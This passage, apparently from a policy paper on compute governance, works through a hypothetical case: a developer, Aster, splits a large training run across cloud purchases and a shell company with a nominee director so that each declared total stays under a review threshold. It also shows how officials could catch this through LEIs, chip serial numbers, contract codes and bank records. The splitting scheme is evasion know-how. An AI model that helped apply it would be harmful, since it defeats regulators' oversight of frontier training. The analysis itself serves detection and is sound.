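| Ultimate parent | Customer | Aster's parent company | Its holding company | None: natural persons (?) | None: non-consolidating (?) |
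| Beneficial owner | Customer | Aster's founder (?) | Two individuals (?) | Nominee director (?) | Aster's founder and the partner's owner (?) |
| End user | Customer | Itself (?) | Aster's parent company | Itself (?) | Itself (?) |
| Training run | Customer, using the developer's code | R1 (?) | R1 (?) | R2 (?) | R1 (?) |
| Contract code | Provider | Its own | Its own | Its own | Its own |
| Chips, listed by serial number | Provider | 8,600 | 6,700 | 4,800 | 2,900 |
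| Chip-hours (millions) | Provider | 25.3 | 19.7 | 14.0 | 8.4 |
| Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Provider | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The providers check the LEIs against the public database and verify the signatures with software. Officials use published accounts to confirm the parent companies of Aster Cloud Operations and Kestrin, and they compare the serial numbers with the chip registry. They can also confirm that Kestrin sold its capacity to Aster's parent company, because both companies report the sale with the same contract code.

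The purchases under R1 total 9.5, the amount Aster declared. Officials who investigated only totals of 10.0 or more would not look into R1. If they reviewed anything above 8.0, they would look into R1 but find that its records all agree.

Lowmere's record contains the false entries, and 2.5 is too small to trigger a review. Officials would have to notice that a company with a new LEI and no known staff had rented 4,800 chips. They could then ask its bank where the $28 million for the chips came from. If it came from Aster's parent company, officials would have good reason to doubt what Lowmere declared about its owner, end user and training run. Moving Lowmere's purchase to R1 would bring Aster's total to 12.0.
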